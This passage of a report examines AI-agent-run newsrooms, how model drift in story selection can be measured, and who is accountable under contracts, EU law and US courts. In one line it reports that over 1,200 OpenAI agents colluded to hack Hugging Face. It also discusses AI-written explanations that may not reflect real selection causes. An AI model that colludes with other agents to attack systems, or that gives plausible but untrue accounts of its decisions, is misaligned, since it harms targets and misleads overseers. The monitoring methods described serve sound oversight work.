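A newsroom that uses a language model to score its stories usually keeps an editor to check the scores before publication. Some outlets have dropped that step and run on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a multi-step job, such as finding documents, comparing them and writing an article. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports about 30 such outlets worldwide, based on a database that the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya built. Some of them have an editor review every story, while others leave almost everything to the software.

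Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how any of these outlets' selections have changed over time. The requirements for such a measurement depend on how the outlet works, and three of them work quite differently.

### Five steps without an editor

Redazione Zero is a general-news site in Italy. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and safeguards but does not choose, review or approve stories. Kahn describes the daily sequence:

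1. Every morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently of each other.
2. Automated checks filter what they have found.
3. The system selects stories and writes them, following an editorial charter that the site has made public.
4. Separate AI verifiers check the facts and block an article if they detect an error.
5. A final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

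"The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me," Salmeri told Kahn. He also said that the charter is strictest where his own responsibility is greatest. It bans crime and court reporting. Health stories may not give medical advice or dosages, and no story may make a minor identifiable.

This arrangement makes it easier to separate drift from policy. At the newspapers Breed studied, a shift could begin with a hint from the boss that nobody wrote down. Salmeri doesn't pick stories, so his decisions should reach the page only through the charter, the code and the agents' instructions, and he can date every change to them. If the selection changes while all three and the supply of news stay the same, the likely cause is something he didn't decide, such as an unannounced change in one of the underlying models. But the newsroom has no editor who goes through the candidate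 stories each morning and might notice that a subject has gone missing.

### A public charter as a baseline

Redazione Zero bans crime reports, and anyone can check whether it follows the ban by counting the crime reports in a month of its articles. The count should be zero, so the site could not increase its crime coverage without breaking the rule.

The weak point is stories that could fit more than one category. If prosecutors investigate a minister for taking bribes, Redazione Zero's software could treat the story as politics and run it, or as court news and drop it. If the software came to treat more and more of these cases as politics, court reporting would return while the official count of crime stories stayed at zero. A fixed test deck for this site should therefore contain many borderline stories, such as a mayor who resigns after an arrest or a court ruling that changes pensions.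 The tester would record how many get through each month.

Bans also leave most of the selection open. On a day with a rail strike, a budget vote and a flood, all three stories comply, so the bans don't determine which comes first. A charter can include positive criteria for ranking stories, but these are much harder to check because editors can disagree widely about them, as the European broadcasters' panel did about diversity.

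A charter is a useful baseline only if its versions are dated. If a publisher relaxed its ban on a subject in June, a reader comparing May's stories with July's would see the subject appear but, without the old charter, could not tell whether the publisher had changed its policy or the agents had drifted. Outsiders can guard against this by saving a copy of the charter every week. They would still need the agents' instructions, which may differ from the charter's wording.

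### Where a story drops out

Lewin's food passed through several gates on its way to the table, and so does a story at Redazione Zero. If the system keeps a log of the candidates that survive each step, a tester can calculate a selection ratio for each step, and multiplying these gives the ratio for the whole sequence. Here is an invented example for labour news:

| Step | Labour share, March (%) | Ratio to previous step | Labour share, September (%) | Ratio to previous step |
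|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered | 10 | | 10 | |
| Passed the automated checks | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Selected and written | 12 | 1.2 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Passed the verifiers and published | 12 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.5 |

The overall ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.6, entirely at the verification stage. Perhaps the verifiers have started to block articles that rely on a trade union's statement for their facts. Nobody instructed them about labour news, and a tester who examined only the selecting agent would find nothing wrong.

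Software can automatically log the stories that agents reject, much as Mr. Gates kept a box of rejected copy. But the log would include only stories the agents had gathered. If both agents stopped searching regional newspapers, the stories they missed would not appear in it. To find them, the publisher would have to compare the gathered stories with an independent list, such as everything an Italian news agency sent out that day.

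Two agents gather the news separately at Redazione Zero, so a change in how much their stories overlap could also be a sign of drift. The overlap is the number of stories both agents found divided by the number that at least one of them found. If each brings in 40 stories and 24 are the same, the overlap is 24 / 56, or 0.43. If only 16 are the same a few months later, it is 16 / 64, or 0.25. That would suggest that at least one agent has changed, although the overlap also depends on the news, since both agents will find a major earthquake. Running each agent twice on the same morning would show how much the lists vary by chance.

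The alarm would stay silent if both agents changed in the same way. It also can't reveal a preference that both have always had.

The effect of a change in one agent depends on how the system combines the two lists. If it keeps every story that either agent found, one agent could stop finding labour disputes and readers might never notice, because the other would still supply them. If it keeps only the stories both found, the disputes would disappear from the site. The advantage of the second method is that when one model starts to favour a subject, the extra stories can't reach the page unless the other model finds them too. Comparing the lists would be especially useful for news about OpenAI and Anthropic, since each company's model helps determine whether readers see stories about that company.

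### Explanations that an AI writes afterwards

How reliable the daily editorial is as evidence of why the system made its choices depends on what the final agent receives. If the agent gets only the finished stories and the charter, it can only infer reasons that would fit, as an attentive reader could. If it also gets the log, it can report things that someone else can check, such as a verifier blocking an article over a disputed figure. But a reason recorded in the log may also be text that a model produced to accompany a choice, and the choice may have had other causes.

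Mr. Gates also wrote his rejection notes after the fact, and they were not always consistent. But he had made the decisions himself, and he could leave a dispatch without a note if he did not recall the reason. An agent instructed to write a daily editorial will produce one even if it has no record of the reasons for the decisions. Mr. Gates's notes were also attached to the rejected copy, whereas an editorial that discusses only the published stories gives outsiders no rejected stories to compare them with.

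Salmeri could, for example, test whether the reasons stated in the editorials distinguish the chosen stories from the rest. A person who has not seen the site would read the reasons, with any mention of particular stories removed, and then look at 100 pairs of stories from the same day, one published and one rejected, and guess which was published. Someone guessing at random would get 60 or more right only about 3 percent of the time. A high score would mean that the reasons describe the selection well, though they might not have caused it.

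To test for a cause, he could change the fact the editorial cites. If the stated reason for leading the site with a story is that a reform affects two million pensioners, he could change the figure to two thousand and rerun the selection, say 20 times with each version. If the story leads just as often, the number of pensioners was not the reason. He could do the same with details the editorials never mention, such as the name of the outlet a story came from.

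He could also replace one of the stories the system chose with a rejected one before giving the list to the final agent. If the agent justifies the rejected story just as confidently, its other justifications are weak evidence of why the system chose the other stories.

Plausible editorials could even make drift harder to notice. If the selection shifted from labour news to technology over a year, each day's editorial might still offer a convincing justification for the technology stories in the charter's terms. The editorials' tone could also change because a provider had updated the model that writes them, even if the site's selection stayed the same. The editorials are more useful as dated statements of the outlet's professed values, which a tester can compare with the log. If they mention effects on ordinary households as often as before while the share of such stories halves, the explanation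 no longer matches the selection.

### One name on every story

RuntimeWire, which the technologist Ryan Merket founded in the United States in May 2026, has a person approve at least some of its stories before publication. Its best-known story came from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, where OpenAI disclosed that over 1,200 of its AI agents had communicated with each other to hack the AI company Hugging Face. Merket spotted the disclosure in a live transcript of the presentation and gave the transcript to his agents, which compared it with official materials and records of earlier incidents. He decided himself that the disclosure was news and that the public record was strong enough to support a story. According to Kahn, the first version went online about six minutes after Merket entered the transcript and three hours before Wired published its report.

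Every byline on the site is Merket's, because he answers for every story. He told Kahn that his responsibility begins before an article exists, with choosing the system's priorities and "deciding what can be published automatically". The byline identifies who will fix a mistake, but a reader can't tell from it whether Merket picked the story or the software published it under his rules.

If RuntimeWire's coverage drifted from start-ups to security over a year, the cause might be Merket's interests or a change in a model. If he recorded whether he or a model decided on each story, he could separate the two groups and see which had shifted. His own choices also need checking, because he is a lone editor, like Mr. Gates, and supplies his system with leads. He could rank the same set of old stories every few months, although he might remember his earlier rankings.

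RuntimeWire also has a correction process, and Merket says the system holds a story if the evidence is thin or if it can't attribute a central fact. Corrections are a poor guide to drift in news values, because coverage can include twice as much crime and still be entirely accurate. The held stories would be more informative. If the system began to hold far more stories about small companies than about large ones, perhaps because small companies publish fewer documents, coverage would shift towards large companies without any factual error to correct.

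### An agent with a list of news signals

Alaska News publishes on a much larger scale, with about 20 very local items a day, according to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026). Examples include a new summer sales tax rate in Juneau and a man ticketed for killing a moose out of season. Much of the coverage comes from an agent called Walter, named after the newscaster Walter Cronkite. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* that the people behind Walter include the twin entrepreneurs Lee and Lucas Brown. The site publishes most stories automatically, though people review some of them, according to Chua's *Judgment Call* (2026).

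Nathaniel Herz, executive editor of the Anchorage Press, interviewed the agent about how it works. In the answer Chua quotes, the signals the agent looks for include votes and other decisions, deadlines, spending, changes in the law, safety instructions, conflict, and the people and communities involved. People can also point it to tips and documents. Some of these signals resemble the news values researchers found in newspapers, but surprise is missing, though it is on both Galtung and Ruge's list and Harcup and O'Neill's.

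The list is an AI-written explanation of how stories are selected, so it needs the same checks as Redazione Zero's editorials. It also gives no weights for its criteria. On September 21, 2026, the top story on Alaska News was a man's arrest on a drug warrant after a traffic stop, a subject that Redazione Zero bans. Juneau's $27 million plan to buy out 16 homes at risk of flooding ranked below it, and a $110,693 award to an Alaska company's subsidiary for a medical coder in Kansas appeared further down. The Kansas story matches the list because it involves spending and a named Alaska organization, but few Alaskans would have noticed if it had been left out.

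The three stories were one, two and three hours old, so sorting them by age would have produced the same order. Their order therefore doesn't show that Walter ranks arrests above floods. A tester could capture the page every hour for a few weeks. If an important story sometimes stays above newer ones, the ranking depends on something besides age. The tester would have to keep the location setting the same, because the site puts news from a reader's own area first.

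Herz told the agent that the site carried more stories than any "rational, healthy reader" would want to sort through. Chua, who once ran The Asian Wall Street Journal with about 80 journalists and an average of 24 pages, replies that much of what editors call news judgment is a response to limits on staff and space. If so, removing those limits changes which stories are selected even if values stay the same. Placement then becomes a better sign of drift than inclusion, as at the Wisconsin papers that printed most of their wire copy.

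Herz also raised questions about the founders' motives and politics, since one of them works as a spokesman for Alaska's Republican governor. That is a reason to check the coverage, but it isn't evidence of a slant. Alaska News promises to link every article to its source material, so an outsider could count how many of the governor's announcements became stories each month and do the same for announcements by the governor's opponents. If 30 of the governor's 40 announcements became stories and only 12 of the opponents' 40 did, the gap might come from politics, or from the governor announcing more of the decisions and spending on the agent's list. A change in the gap when the announcements were comparable would indicate drift, unless a founder had ordered the change as a matter of policy.

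Other newsrooms may not cover the public meetings that the site exists to cover, which would leave no other editorial choices to compare with the site's. Chua notes that machine-written stories of this kind compete with "a *lack* of stories". But the site publishes a calendar of upcoming meetings, which on September 21 included a public works committee in Juneau and the board of a state development authority in Kotzebue. An outsider could count which bodies' meetings led to an article each month and get rough selection ratios without the company's help. The calendar is an imperfect record of the meetings available to cover, since it also listed a college's visit to a high school in New Mexico, so the outsider should add the public notices that the agencies issue.

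## Who answers for an AI curator: editors, vendors, platforms and the law

Emilio Salmeri and Ryan Merket both say that they answer for what their agents publish, but such a promise means little unless somebody can hold them to it. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposed a definition of accountability that Facchini adopts. It requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a press council or an arbitrator. Readers are a weak forum because they can complain or cancel a subscription but cannot make an editor open the log of rejected stories.

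### Deciding and answering

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviewed 209 books, articles and reports on journalism and AI, and divided editorial authority into three parts. Decision rights are the power to choose what to publish and how to present it. Epistemic warrant is other people's acceptance that someone's claims to knowledge are legitimate. Responsibility is the obligation to answer for the result.

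Mr. Gates had all three for the pages he filled. He picked the stories, had the experience to justify his choices, and would have had to answer to his employer for a bad page. Suppose the same desk now gets a list of stories ranked by a language model every evening, and the editor publishes the top 20 after replacing one. The editor could replace any of the others, so nobody has formally given up the right to decide, but in practice the model has made 19 of the 20 choices. If colleagues defend a story's place by pointing to its score, some of the epistemic warrant has moved to the model too. The editor is still responsible for the page, and angry readers will call the editor if the list buries a report on a chemical leak.

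Sorrentino and colleagues call this an internal migration of authority, and describe how it can happen without any policy. People tend to assume that a computer's output is more objective than a person's opinion. A language model can also imitate a newsroom's style, which staff normally take as a sign that an editor has checked the text. Rejecting a suggestion can take more effort than accepting it, especially near a deadline. In an external migration, control passes to the platforms and vendors that supply the software. Small newsrooms are more exposed to this because they have less money to build an alternative and less power to negotiate.

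The review brings together research from several fields and doesn't measure how much authority has moved in any newsroom. An editor who makes few changes to the model's list may agree with it or may have stopped deciding. With the staff's consent, a newsroom could find out which by putting a few stories in obviously wrong places on some nights. An editor who is still deciding would catch most of them.

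If the model makes 19 of the 20 choices and its vendor updates it, the desk has in effect changed editors. Nobody at the newspaper decided to make that change, and the same person still answers for the page.

### Oversight inside the newsroom

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries in 2026. Almost all the newsrooms relied on human review as their main safeguard, but several interviewees said it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the work fell on already overloaded middle managers. Scroll, an Indian news site, limited how much AI-assisted text its staff have to review because checking it tired them so much.

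Even a rested reviewer who checks one story at a time will miss drift. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of translation software that uses male pronouns too often. Nobody can tell from one text, but the pattern is visible in 10,000. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, also wants people to look for patterns across the whole output. The same applies to story selection. If a home page goes from 20 crime stories a month to 40, an editor could review them one by one, agree that each of the 40 deserves its place, and never notice the increase.

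Some large broadcasters have appointed staff for this work. The BBC's team covers governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation and data science, while a separate unit sets the editorial principles. Czech Television appointed its first responsible AI officer in January 2026. A team like this could be a forum in Bovens's sense if it can question the department that runs a ranker and have the ranker switched off. The interviews record what leaders say they have set up, so they don't show whether any team has done so. Most newsrooms are probably further behind. Sharma cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which 57 percent had no one representing AI in the organization.

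### A union takes its employer to arbitration

The political news organization Politico had to answer to an outside arbitrator for its use of AI. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico's first contract with its journalists' union, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

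The dispute was about two products: "Live Summaries", which covered the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, and "Report-Builder", which generated policy reports for subscribers from March 2025. The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) lists some of the errors the union alleged. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide barred. One report stated that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling overturned in 2022, was still law, and others described lobbying campaigns by groups that did not exist.

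On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico's use of both products had broken the contract. Politico had not given proper notice or bargained, and it had published the output without the required oversight. The summaries had appeared near the top of the home page without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. The arbitrator wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This account comes mainly from the union, which won, but *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces a statement in which management did not dispute the findings. Management said that it respected the decision and that the company had to adapt quickly to a changing industry.

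The remedy took several more months to negotiate. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

This meets Bovens's definition in full, since management had to explain itself to someone who could rule against it, and lost two products as a result. But the same procedure would work less well against drift. The duty to give notice applied to new tools, and a vendor's unannounced update to an old one might not count. The union could also point to printed errors, but if the software had gradually stopped mentioning labour disputes, each summary might still have been accurate. The ruling came 15 months after the union's first grievance, whereas some of the changes Vasilyev recorded lasted less than a week.

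Other contracts require human oversight of each piece of content. One at the publisher Ziff Davis, which Nieman Lab reviewed in 2024, requires human editors to direct and review anything that generative AI creates. This requirement still applies when the model changes, but it has the same weakness as all story-by-story review. Many journalists have no such contract. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites a 2022 survey in which only about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union.

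### What European law asks of platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms answer to a regulator. The European Commission supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the DSA's strictest rules apply to them. Five sets of duties affect their recommenders.

| Duty | What a very large platform has to do | Value for detecting drift |
|---|---|---|
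| Disclosure (Article 27) | State the main ranking parameters in its terms, with the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them | Gives outsiders a text to compare over time, but no exact weights |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess risks to elections, media pluralism, health and other interests every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them; then reduce the risks | The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years |
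| Audit (Article 37) | Pay for an independent audit every year | The auditor checks compliance with the law, which doesn't require stable rankings |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user | Provides a second feed for comparison |
| Researcher access (Article 40) | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks, and open public data to other eligible researchers | Lets outsiders repeat a measurement |

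None of these duties forbids drift. A feed could come to favour crime stories or one party's posts, and the platform would still comply if it had properly assessed the resulting risks and taken reasonable steps to reduce them. Much depends on which changes have a "critical impact". A platform would struggle to argue that a wholly new ranking model doesn't qualify, but it might never assess a routine retraining that shifts the feed just as far.

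The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, they covered X's recommender, handling of illegal content, design, advertising records and treatment of researchers. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its ranking algorithms until the end of that year. The order should cover the reported switch to AI ranking that November, so the Commission may be able to obtain records from before and after the switch, which outside researchers lack.

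In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The fine did not concern ranking. On January 26, 2026, the Commission extended its recommender investigation, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the extension covers the switch to ranking based on Grok. The same day, the Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's features within X, which users had used to make sexualized images of real people.

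The part of the case about researchers has moved faster. In July X promised to screen researchers' applications more quickly, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. The European Commission gave X six months to do this, followed by an external audit (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had judged the audit measures and therefore the whole plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points. X is meanwhile asking an EU court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

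By early December 2026, three years after the case began, the Commission had announced no findings on X's recommender and had not decided the Grok investigation. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If a platform can choose which systems to assess, a change in ranking could also escape scrutiny.

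The Commission has got further with TikTok, preliminarily finding in November 2026 that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of its feed repeatedly showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls these sequences "rabbit holes". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the alleged breaches are of Articles 34 and 35, and that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. A company that receives preliminary findings can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services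 Act* (2026), which describes the same procedure in a case about scam advertisements.

### A label for AI-written news

A newspaper that publishes its own stories is not normally an online platform under the DSA, but it does have to follow the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text to disclose that AI generated it, if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

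The exception applies only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If an editor checks an AI-written report on a council meeting and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it, the report needs no label. At Redazione Zero, where nobody reviews the stories, the exception would apply only if Salmeri's charter and automated checks count as editorial control. That is doubtful, and a site like his would be safer labelling its stories.

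Veronika Macurova Krizova, Czech Television's responsible AI officer, took part in working groups for the EU's code of practice on labelling. She told the Reuters Institute that she doubts the exception for reviewed articles will work well in practice, because a reviewer can easily approve a nearly finished article without opening the sources the software cites. A newsroom could then avoid the label even if the review changed nothing in the article.

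The labelling rule in Article 50 covers writing text but not selecting it, so a site whose software chooses and orders articles by human journalists doesn't need a label, however much the choices change. Under European law, a newspaper therefore has to explain its ranker much less than X does. Caution is reasonable here, because a regulator with the power to question a newspaper's choice of stories could abuse that power. But if a home page drifts, its readers have to rely on the publisher, a press council or the newspaper's staff.

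### Whose speech is a ranking?

US courts have instead considered whether a platform's ranking is its own speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and the platforms' trade groups sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of what the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to select and order posts. The First Amendment protects those choices, as it protects a newspaper editor's, and a state may not override them to get the mix of views it prefers. Three justices regarded this part of the opinion as non-binding.

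The majority did not settle the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines what is hateful. Drift makes that question harder to answer, because the owners did not choose the change in the model's behaviour, even if they chose the original behaviour.

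Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied *Moody* to a liability case, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok's feed had recommended a video of the challenge to her. A trial judge had dismissed the lawsuit under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of what other people post. The appeals court revived much of the lawsuit, reasoning that if recommending a video is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 doesn't protect the recommendation, because the law covers only other people's content.

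The court did not find TikTok liable. The mother still had to prove that the company was legally at fault, and TikTok could raise other defences. Other federal appeals courts applied Section 230 to Facebook's recommendations in 2019 and 2025, so the result depends on where someone sues. A platform now has reason to call its ranking editorial judgment when a state tries to regulate it, and a neutral response to users when one of them sues.

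Neither case helps someone who objects only that a feed has begun to favour crime stories or one party. Such a shift is not a legal wrong in itself, and the First Amendment would protect it if the owner had chosen it. US courts provide Bovens's forum only for people who can show an injury. In Europe the Commission can question a platform before anyone has proved an injury, but only about the categories of risk the DSA lists.

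### Answering for a model that someone else can change

Under all of these rules, whoever publishes or ranks the news is responsible for it, even if another company controls the model. Facchini argues that accounts of accountability have usually assumed that whoever explains a system also decides when it changes. A newsroom that rents a model doesn't decide this, and its last audit may go out of date without its knowledge. Some would say it is unfair to hold the editor responsible, and others would say it is ineffective, because punishing someone who could not have prevented a change doesn't prevent the next one.

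The charge of unfairness is the weaker one. Newspapers have long published material they could not fully check, such as dispatches from news agencies. Courts in many US states excuse a newspaper that reprints a defamatory report from a reputable agency if it had no reason to doubt the report. Applied to AI, the same principle would excuse an editor for the first days after a vendor's unannounced update, but not for letting the ranking run unchecked for six months.

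The charge of emptiness is harder to dismiss. If a press council asks why labour news disappeared in June and the editor can only reply that the vendor must have changed something, the council has nothing to judge. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at Der Spiegel, reacted with "We scream" when he described this position to the Reuters Institute. He said a newsroom hands its journalism to a system it doesn't control, which takes it apart, reassembles it and attaches the newsroom's name.

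The usual reply is that a publisher can pick its vendor, fix the model version by contract or stop using the system. Each option helps to some extent.

Switching vendors works best when the problem is the vendor's conduct, such as changing models without notice. It works less well against a preference that most models share, such as the one for prestigious universities in Facchini's tests.

A contract can do more because it can make the vendor accountable to the newsroom, with the newsroom entitled to ask questions and withhold payment if the answers are poor. Each term below would cover a kind of change that has already happened to someone.

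| Contract term | What the editor could then explain | Example of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer carries an exact version number | Which model ranked a particular story | Claude Sonnet 5's different answers on six days in September 2026 |
| The vendor gives notice of every change, including to filters and default settings | Why the ranking moved on a particular date | Claude Fable 5's return with a new safety filter |
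| The old version stays available beside the new one for some weeks | How the two rank the same stories | Google's redirection of Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| The newsroom may end the contract if the vendor changes hands | Who now controls the ranker | The Globe and Mail's sale of Sophi |

Facchini recommends the version record for every response and says regulators should require providers to announce changes. Until regulators do, newsrooms have to negotiate these terms themselves, and many don't seem to try. CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology, notes that newsroom policies on new technology rarely address procurement, even though a vendor's algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions.

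Factchequeado, a fact-checking organization for Spanish speakers in the United States, got the vendor of its chatbot to run regular automated tests, and it runs its own every two weeks. But the vendor is the technology arm of Maldita, the Spanish fact-checker that helped to found Factchequeado, so this was not a typical negotiation. A local newspaper would have far less influence over Google or OpenAI. Publishers could bargain together, and more than 30 media organizations have joined a coalition called Spur to set standards for their dealings with AI platforms. A vendor that builds on another company's model also has little influence over its supplier, and cannot safely promise more stability than that supplier does.

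A contract that fixes the model version protects a publisher less than it appears to. The dated version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested behaved differently after a year, and the provider can still retire it. A publisher has firmer control if it runs an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, on its own machines, because the model then changes only when the publisher replaces it. This requires hardware and skilled staff. The frozen model also keeps whatever preferences it started with, and its knowledge of the news gradually goes out of date.

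Any publisher can stop using a system, but sometimes the disruption would be unacceptable. Politico could withdraw its two products because its newsroom had covered politics without them. The Globe and Mail used Sophi to place nearly every story, so if it had switched Sophi off, it would have had to find editors to arrange dozens of pages the same day. A publisher that keeps enough editors to do that can reasonably be expected to answer for a ranker it rents. A publisher that has dismissed those editors still answers for the page, but it may have to leave a faulty ranker running while it looks for a replacement.

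## What the cases share, and a monitoring routine built from them

The table compares how people noticed a change or a fault in each of the main cases, and what happened next.

| Case | What selected | Who could see a shift | What revealed it | Time taken | Correction | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peoria wire desk, 1949 and 1966 | One editor | Researchers with the full wire copy | Selection ratios | 17 years between measurements | None | The editor, to his employer |
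| German news site, January 2018 | Recommender for one slot | The publisher | Clicks compared with the editor's page | 6 days | Faulty date in the code | Not reported |
| The Globe and Mail, Trump coverage | Sophi | Home page editors | Their own reading of the page | Not reported | Editors cut the coverage back | The editors |
| Facebook's 2018 weights | Ranking by predicted reactions | Staff with internal data | Surveys, complaints, data on angry reactions | 32 months until the angry reaction counted for nothing | Some of the weights | Executives, after a leak |
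| Facebook's demotion fault, 2021–22 | The same feed | Engineers | Views of repeat offenders' posts | About 5 months from surge to repair | The fault | A spokesman, after a press report |
| X, July 2024 | Ranked feed | Outsiders, in part | Jump in views and likes | Not reported | None known | Nobody |
| Grok, July 2025 | Chatbot with a new instruction | Anyone who read its posts | The posts | Days | The instruction | xAI |
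| Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, September 2026 | Chatbots scoring political actions | An outside researcher | Fixed questions asked twice a day | Found in the data afterwards | Old behaviour returned unexplained | Nobody |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 and 2026 | Model choosing startups | An outside researcher | The same prompts a year apart | A year | None | Nobody |
| Politico, 2024–25 | Software writing summaries and reports | Staff and readers | Printed errors | 15 months from grievance to ruling | Both products withdrawn | Management, to an arbitrator |
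| Redazione Zero, 2026 | AI agents | The publisher, if the system keeps logs | No published measurement | – | – | The publisher |

People found a problem fastest when a comparison was already running, as on the German news site. Facebook seems to have had nothing similar for its demotion system. Grok is an exception because its posts were so extreme that nobody needed a baseline to notice the problem.

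The people who found a shift usually could not correct it themselves, though the editors at The Globe and Mail could. Companies mostly answered for their systems after a leak, a scandal or a grievance. Politico was the only company that an outsider ruled against, and that dispute was about errors rather than drift.

The table is also a biased sample, because it can include only changes that somebody noticed, and sudden changes are easier to notice. A subject that lost a tenth of its space every year would probably not appear in it. We therefore can't tell from the table whether slow drift is rare or common but unmeasured. A monitoring routine should be especially good at finding slow changes.

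### Values and records

Suppose a local news site's recommender fills 200 home-page slots a week and normally gives 12 percent of them to local government. The editors start by writing down what they want from the page, specifically enough that someone could show the page had failed. They might write that local government should get about 12 percent of the slots, and that a council decision affecting the whole town should rank above a burglary.

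They date this document and file it with the ranker's weights, any prompts, the exact model version and a log of later changes. If an engineer gives reading time more weight, the log should include who approved the change and how they expected it to affect the mix of stories.

The prompts need the same care. Facchini saved the full text of every prompt in 2025 and could show that they matched the 2026 prompts byte for byte, so a change of wording could not explain GPT-4.1's different answers. A newsroom can make this check with a hash, a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters a single character.

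The site saves the pool of eligible stories along with the page. For each story it should keep the text, the category, the score, the position, the number of readers who saw it and any rule that excluded it. Keeping the text lets editors relabel old stories if they later change their minds about what counts as local government.

### Testing the machine and the editors

The fixed test deck might consist of 100 old stories. Rare but important kinds of story need a larger share of the deck than they have in ordinary coverage. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix tests the language models that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Bad explanations are rare in practice, but they made up about 54 percent of the roughly 900 test examples because Netflix wanted to measure how many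 its models would catch. A news site could similarly include plenty of borderline stories, such as a councillor's arrest.

The site runs the deck on a schedule and after every known change to the model. Facchini recommends retesting after a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint (a code some providers attach to an answer to identify the configuration that produced it). The scheduled runs are meant to catch version drift, which usually comes without a dated notice.

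A weekly test can miss a short episode. Based on the dates Vasilyev gives for Opus 5's unusual answers, a weekly test would have missed the episode if it was scheduled for either of two weekdays. Running 20 stories every day and the whole deck every month would leave smaller gaps. Each time, the site should run the deck at least twice, in the same set of shuffled orders, to measure the noise floor.

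Every few months, editors rescore a sample from the deck, mixed with new stories, without seeing the machine's scores or their own earlier ones. The same editors should do this each time, so that a change of panel isn't mistaken for a change of standards. Suppose an editor rescores 40 stories on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average falls by 0.4. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average change is 1 / √40, or about 0.16. The fall is about 2.5 times that, so it is probably more than the editor's usual inconsistency.

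The two sets of results are most useful together:

| Machine's scores on old stories | Editors' scores on old stories | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | If the page has changed: supply, readers' behaviour, or rules applied after scoring |
| Changed | Same | The model, its prompt or its settings |
| Same | Changed | The editors' standards |
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | The age of the stories, or a cause that affected both |

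### Alarm rules

Somebody has to decide in advance how large a change deserves attention. If each of the 200 slots had an independent 12 percent chance of going to local government, the standard deviation of the weekly share would be

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

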